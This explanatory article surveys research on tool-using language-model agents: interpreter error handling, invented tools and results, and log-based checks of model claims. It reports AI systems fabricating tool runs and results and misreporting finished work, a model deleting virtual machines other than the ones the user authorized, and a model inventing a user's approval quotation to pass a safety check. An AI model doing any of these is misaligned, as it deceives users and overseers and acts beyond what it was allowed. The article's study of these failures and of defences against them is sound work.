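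Hard problems could explain both the failed calls and the wrong answers. But the researchers also changed how the software handled failures, which gives stronger evidence.

Normally, every failed program and error message stays in the text the model uses to predict its next attempt. In one recorded run, the model stopped checking its work after a series of errors and jumped to a wrong conclusion. In another, it kept retrying until it ran out of turns. At least one run in 20 used all 50 allowed calls. When the model fixed an error, it usually needed only a few attempts.

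PruneTIR therefore adds three rules, none of which requires training:

- When a call succeeds after one or more failures, the software deletes the failed attempts and keeps the working code.
- If an error is followed by two more failed attempts, the software deletes them all and has the model try again from the point before the first error.
- If that happens twice in a row, the software tells the model to continue without the interpreter for a while.

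| Rules in use | Correct answers | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 7.7 |
| Deleting failures after a success | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Also starting again when stuck | 69.6% | 4.9 |
| Also suspending the interpreter | 72.7% | 4.2 |

Starting again helped the most. The model repeated its mistakes less often once the software had deleted them, apparently because it tends to copy old errors that are still in the text. After the model had fixed an undefined name, for instance, the same type of error came back an average of 0.15 times per problem, compared with 0.33 when the mistakes were left in.

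A drawback of suspending the interpreter is that the model has to do its own arithmetic again. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of problems, accuracy was almost the same with this last rule (35.4%) as without it (35.5%). The three rules together helped the larger Qwen3-14B less, raising its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 71.7% to 76.0%.

Stopping the model sooner can also keep faulty code out of the text. Normally, an interpreter runs only after the model has written the whole program, even if the second line will fail. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Executing as You Generate*, built a system that runs each statement as soon as the model finishes it. This works because a model never edits tokens it has already written. The system makes exceptions for code that deletes files or uses the network, since running it early could do harm that later code was meant to prevent.

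If a statement fails, the system can interrupt the model at once and return the error. On data-analysis tasks, this raised the share of successful repairs by up to 44.3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gain to stopping the model before it writes more code that would tie it to the mistake. Generative compilation returns compiler errors early for a similar reason. Neither system would flag the simple-interest program, because it produces no error.

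### Habits that go with correct answers

A model that checks its intermediate results has a better chance of noticing such a silent mistake. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for four habits in solutions that used code:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or giving up an approach that isn't working
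- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the result the problem asks for

Three small models were compared on SymBench, a set of puzzles and mathematical tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of them, Qwen2.5 7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. A larger model judged how often each showed habits such as backtracking and setting subgoals, and it found every habit most often in Qwen3-8B. Backtracking appeared in 44% of Qwen3-8B's solutions, compared with 9% and 7% for the other two. Subgoals were common in all three models, so they did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. The comparison can't show that the habits caused the better results, because it covers only three models, which differ in many other ways.

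The researchers then tried to cause the habits directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite training examples so that the solutions showed all four habits, and trained three models on these examples, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on three sets of mathematics problems after both stages.

| Model | Ordinary training | Training with the four habits |
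|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-8B picked up the habits, but its score still fell by more than eight points. It also used words such as "check" and "wait" less often than after ordinary training, which may mean it questioned its own work less. Forcing models to use such words did not reliably help. When the software made the original Qwen3-8B continue with "let" each time it tried to stop reasoning, its score on SymBench's mathematical tasks rose from 28.9% to 30.1%, while "wait" lowered it to 28.7%. The smaller Qwen3-4B did worse on these tasks with either word.

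The rewritten examples did help the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not gone through the later stages of training, so they may be most useful for models that have not already learned effective methods.

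## Invented tools, invented results and errors in using real ones

An interpreter can correct a model's arithmetic only if the model runs it and reports the output. Models sometimes make up the output without running the interpreter, or call a tool that doesn't exist.

Suppose a shop's AI assistant has one tool, `get_stock`, which returns how many units of an item are in the warehouse. The assistant can go wrong in five ways.

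| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Calling a tool that does not exist | A customer asks for a price, and the model calls `get_price`. |
| Using an unsuitable tool | For the same question, the model calls `get_stock`, receives 12 and answers that the item costs $12. |
| Claiming a run that never happened | The model writes that it checked the warehouse and found 12 units, but it made no call. |
| Contradicting a correct result | The tool returns 12 and the model reports 21. |
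| Accepting a faulty result | The database fails, the tool returns an empty value, and the model reports that the item is out of stock. |

Tool hallucination includes inventing a tool, choosing an unsuitable one and inventing a result. A model that misreports a real result or passes on a faulty one has made a suitable call, but the user still gets a wrong value.

Invented tools are the easiest of these errors to catch, because the surrounding software has a list of the tools it offers. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a program that rejects any call unless the tool is on the list and the arguments match its definition. The program blocks a call to `get_price` if no such tool exists, but it accepts a valid call to `get_stock` even when the question is about prices and `get_stock` is the wrong tool. It also can't detect when the model's output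 reports a call that was never made, because there is no call to check.

### Requests that no available tool can meet

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report that they lack the right tool. They selected 296 tools and used ChatGPT-4o to write two requests for each. Reviewers removed any request that a model could partly answer from general knowledge.

In the no-tool test, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, but the model has none. When asked to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`, Qwen2.5 7B replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville. In the distractor test, the model has only an unrelated tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that the tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies and counted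 any direct answer as a hallucination.

The no-tool requests already name the tool, so the model doesn't have to invent one. This test mostly measures whether the model accepts the user's false assumption and makes up a result.

Yin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5 7B on problems that require tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. Both versions had the same problems, rewards and settings.

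| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucinated with no tool | Hallucinated with an unrelated tool | Score on tool problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The researchers conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step rather than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better. Every training problem came with the tools it needed, so training never rewarded declining. The reasoning version may have hallucinated more just because it learned more thoroughly not to decline. Comparing versions with and without reasoning that score the same on the tool problems would help separate these explanations.

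Practice with tools can't be the whole cause, because training on the school math problems in GSM8K, which also always have an answer, raised both rates too. The model also didn't become much worse at following instructions in general. After the tool training with reasoning, its score on one test of that ability fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at those two tests would have thought the agent had improved.

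Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. After the math training, its internal representations of tool requests had changed more than those of math problems. But in the model trained on tools, both had changed by similar amounts, so these measurements don't establish why the hallucinations increased.

### Switching reasoning on and off

The effect was much smaller in most models that their developers had already trained to reason. Qwen3 8B and 32B let users switch reasoning on and off. For the other models, the table compares an ordinary version with a separate reasoning version. Each cell gives the hallucination rate without reasoning, then with it.

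| Model | No tool | Unrelated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1 / 5.4% | 36.2 / 56.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.1 / 8.8% | 46.6 / 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, later release | 3.4 / 29.4% | 24.0 / 32.1% |
| Qwen3 235B, later release | 3.7 / 6.1% | 23.3 / 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1, 671B | 10.8 / 17.6% | 33.8 / 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1.0 / 4.4% | 15.5 / 21.3% |

For Qwen3 8B, the increase in the no-tool test is four more replies out of 296, which could easily be chance. In the distractor test, it is about 61 more. The rates rose in every pair, so the effect is probably real, but none of these increases is close to the jump to 90.2%, which was found in one small model after one kind of training.

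### The cost of the remedies

Yin and colleagues added a ban on unlisted tools to the prompt for the model that hallucinated in 90.2% of cases. The ban lowered that rate only to 87.5%, and the rate in the distractor test only from 100% to 98.9%.

The other remedy was direct preference optimization, the method that Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used to improve reasoning with an interpreter. The preferred answer was to say so when the tool was missing and to use the tool when it was available, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. This lowered the two rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, still above their levels before any training. The score on tool problems fell from 0.45 to 0.34, a loss of about half of what the model had gained.

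The paper's tests of two remedies on one 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for its claim that this trade-off is unavoidable, and newer commercial models have improved in both respects. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (a developer's report on a new model) that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating in 84.8% of tests that required a capability it lacked, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier Claude model. Mythos Preview was also Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Reasoning may still increase hallucination, but developers can evidently offset the effect. A 15.2% failure rate is high for an agent that works unattended.

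### Runs that never happened

In a well-known early case from April 2025, the research organization Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave one and said it had tested it in Python. The number wasn't prime, and when the user pointed this out, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. In other conversations, it claimed to have run code on its own laptop.

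The surrounding software can make such claims more likely. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 older models with simulated tools for tasks such as checking the weather. The study's software didn't pause the model after a tool call, so the model could write a final answer containing the result it predicted. The software then accepted the answer and ended the run without making the call.

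This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model received no tool result. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs contained an invented result. These are low estimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model acting as judge flagged. Qwen2.5 14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Part of the remedy is therefore to program the software to pause the model after each call.

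*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects bug reports of similar problems from Claude Code users. In these reports, the model gave results before parallel tasks had finished or after some had been canceled. The reports are anecdotal, so they don't show how common the problem is.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, the model's final report contradicted what it had done in 0.18% of training episodes. On the same kinds of task, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The automatic check flagged only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

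How much higher depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June system card reported dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet figure is more than a hundred times its rate in training, presumably because the summary test creates situations where a false report is more likely. Newer models do better on both measures, but neither is a general rate of false claims.

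Such claims can also end up in a finished document. According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes how the model edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, when the model had done neither.

### Real tools with the wrong arguments

An agent can call a real tool but base the call on a guess. *StateMirror* (2026) reports at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents, and attributes these calls to assumptions the agents had not checked against their environment. The share was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. Many of these calls must have done little harm, since almost a third of the successful runs contained one. Failed runs may also be longer, which would give an agent more chances to guess wrong.

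A wrong guess is more dangerous when the tool returns something that looks like an answer. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on Qwen3 32B, that analyzed factory data. When a user asked about defects at "the bonding station", the agent queried a station called BOND-1. The factory had no station of that name, so the query returned no rows. The agent treated the empty result as zero defects and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In an experiment with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers it used.

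The check on tool names and arguments described earlier would accept BOND-1, because the tool allowed any text as a station name. The check could reject the name if the tool's definition listed the real stations. The tool could also return an "unknown station" error instead of an empty table.

A model can still choose the wrong name from a list of valid ones. In another incident with GPT-5.6 Sol, a user authorized it to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The model couldn't find them and ran the cleanup on three others. Those machines existed, so only comparing them with the user's request would have revealed the mistake.

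Agents seldom notice such an error from the result. In each agent's first call, Gurram replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London, and let the agent continue with the result. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the models gave wrong answers on 67.1% of the tasks they had solved with the original call.

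### Failures that look like successes

In Gurram's experiment, the tool worked properly but its output addressed the wrong question. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) instead tested correct calls to a tool that returned nothing usable. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now old, had to look up exact values that only the tool could provide, such as an account balance, and every reply from the tool was faulty.

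Some replies had an error status, and others had the status "ok" but contained no usable value. The table shows how often the model then misled the user, either by presenting a value without a warning or by giving a false reason for not answering. Each row covers 86 requests.

| Reply from the tool | Status | Misleading responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Unreadable value, such as `#Zx!!` | ok | 23.3% |
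| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Missing field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The model made mistakes only when a call failed without an error status and it had to infer the failure.

The highest rates may overstate the harm, though, because fabrications include errors a customer would notice, such as a balance of `#Zx!!`, as well as ones they probably wouldn't, such as a made-up balance of $4,182.30. Outdated values and missing data read as zero are also hard to notice, so the lower rates in the table may matter more.

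Overall, 97 of 688 responses (14.10%) were misleading. Sethi and colleagues reduced this to 6 (0.87%) by instructing the model to write a line before each answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Instructions to check the result helped less, leaving rates of 4.51% and 6.54%. The status line probably works better because it gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering. Software can also read the line, and when the model wrote "FAILED", the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time.

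This experiment can't show how often the line would make a model reject a good result. Since every tool reply was faulty, a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly.

Fixing the tool would avoid the problem. A program can check that a balance is a number and that its date is recent, and return an error if not. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as a next step but haven't tested it. Lanser-CLI applies the same idea, with separate error codes for a missing name and a language server that isn't ready.

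### When the tool and the model disagree

A tool may return a different answer from the one the model would have given. If the model would have answered 30,071,303 for 4,837 × 6,219 and the interpreter returns 30,081,303, the model should use the interpreter's answer. But it should not accept a reading of 480°C for Oslo from a weather tool. An instruction to always trust the tool, or to always trust the model's own answer, will therefore sometimes fail.

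Models can abandon correct answers too readily. *ClashEval*, a 2024 study cited by Sethi and colleagues, found that altered documents overrode what models correctly knew. The documentation experiment by Jain and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how often this happens, although documentation is not quite the same as a tool's result. With about half of the entries wrong, GPT-4o's score on common calls fell from 93.7% to 54.6%. If the right documentation did no harm, GPT-4o must have been correct only about 15% of the time with the wrong entry, which means it gave up a call it knew in roughly five cases out of six.

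The opposite error, contradicting a correct result, seems to be less common. In Gurram's ordinary runs, DeepSeek-V3 made the right calls with the right arguments 73.9% of the time, and 69.3% of its runs were correct overall. So at most 4.6% of its runs could have misreported a correct result, and some of those failed for other reasons, such as leaving out a required value. Among the seven models, GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap between the two rates, at 10.4 points. But the data was simulated, so the models had no memorized answers to use instead. They might ignore a tool more often when its result conflicts with a fact they have memorized.

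### Linking each statement to a log

Software can catch invented runs and misreported results by comparing the model's statements with a record of what happened.

1. The surrounding software records each tool call with its arguments and result, and gives the entry a number.
2. The model adds the entry number to every value or name it takes from a tool, as in "12 units in stock (call 7)".
3. The software checks that call 7 exists, that it asked about the right item and that it returned 12.

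Software can check a model's claims against a log of its tool calls. Suppose `get_stock` returns 12 units for an item. The check will catch a model that reports 21 units, or one that reports a result without having called the tool, because the log has no entry for that call. It won't detect a faulty result that the model copies correctly. It also won't detect a false claim that the item costs $12, unless the software also checks what kind of value `get_stock` returns.

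The software, not the model, has to write the log. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, earlier Claude models frequently wrote fake tool calls with fake results. The software also has to keep the record of what the user said. In one case in Anthropic's September system card, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and Claude Fable 5.1 supplied an approving quotation that the user had never written. A simple search of the user's real messages would have exposed this.

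The links also have to be explicit. Gurram tested a simpler rule that blocked any answer containing a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule blocked 62 answers, but only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. This was worse than blocking answers at random, partly because the rule flagged numbers in lists and dates. Such a rule can also block a correct average, since the average may not appear in any tool result. For a calculated number, the link should point to the program that produced it.

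A person who only reads the answer can easily miss an invented result. Gurram compared the verdicts of three human reviewers with those of a program that checked the calls, the arguments and the reported values against recomputed results. The program and the majority of reviewers disagreed on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed results supported the program in 16 of these and the reviewers in none, and two were unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the reviewers had accepted it. The reviewers had seen a description of each task but not the correct values. The program must be given the right calls in advance, so it is better suited to testing agents than to everyday use.

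A logged tool call also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a deception test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", for a behavior the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. A check that only looks for a tool call would accept such an answer.

### A worked case: citations to source code

The same method works for explanations of code. Arafat (2025) built a system that answers questions about a software project and must cite the lines it relies on. It retrieves pieces of code by matching words and meaning, then adds files connected to them by import statements. The model answers with citations such as `[routing/map.py:498-512]`, and the system checks that each cited range overlaps code it retrieved.

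The overlap check compares line numbers. If the system retrieved lines 480–520 of that file, a citation of lines 498–512 passes because it starts before line 520 and ends after line 480. Two of Arafat's examples of bad citations would fail the check. Code Llama cited lines 800–850 of a file with only 664 lines, and ChatGPT cited `auth/validator.py`, a file that did not exist.

Arafat tested the system with 180 questions about 30 Python projects and reports 92% citation accuracy with "zero hallucinations". Here, "zero hallucinations" means that every citation matched retrieved code, which the software enforces by design. The 92% accuracy shows that a citation can pass this check and still be inaccurate.

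A correct citation can also accompany a wrong explanation. Suppose the cited lines stop with an error when a web address is unknown, but the model writes that they redirect the visitor to the home page. The citation still passes because the file exists and the cited lines overlap the retrieved ones. The overlap rule would also accept a citation of lines 1–600 that includes the retrieved lines, though it would hardly help a reader find them.

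The check also can't detect what an answer leaves out. In a third example, Mistral explained how a project handles errors and cited the routing code but not the file that defines the errors. Arafat lists this among the failures that the overlap check prevents, but every citation in such an answer can be valid. Retrieving connected files makes the model more likely to receive the missing code but doesn't ensure that the model uses it.

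The check compares citations with the retrieved code rather than the whole project, so it can reject a correct citation if retrieval misses the right file. A programmer still has to read the cited lines to judge whether the explanation is right, but valid citations make those lines much quicker to find.
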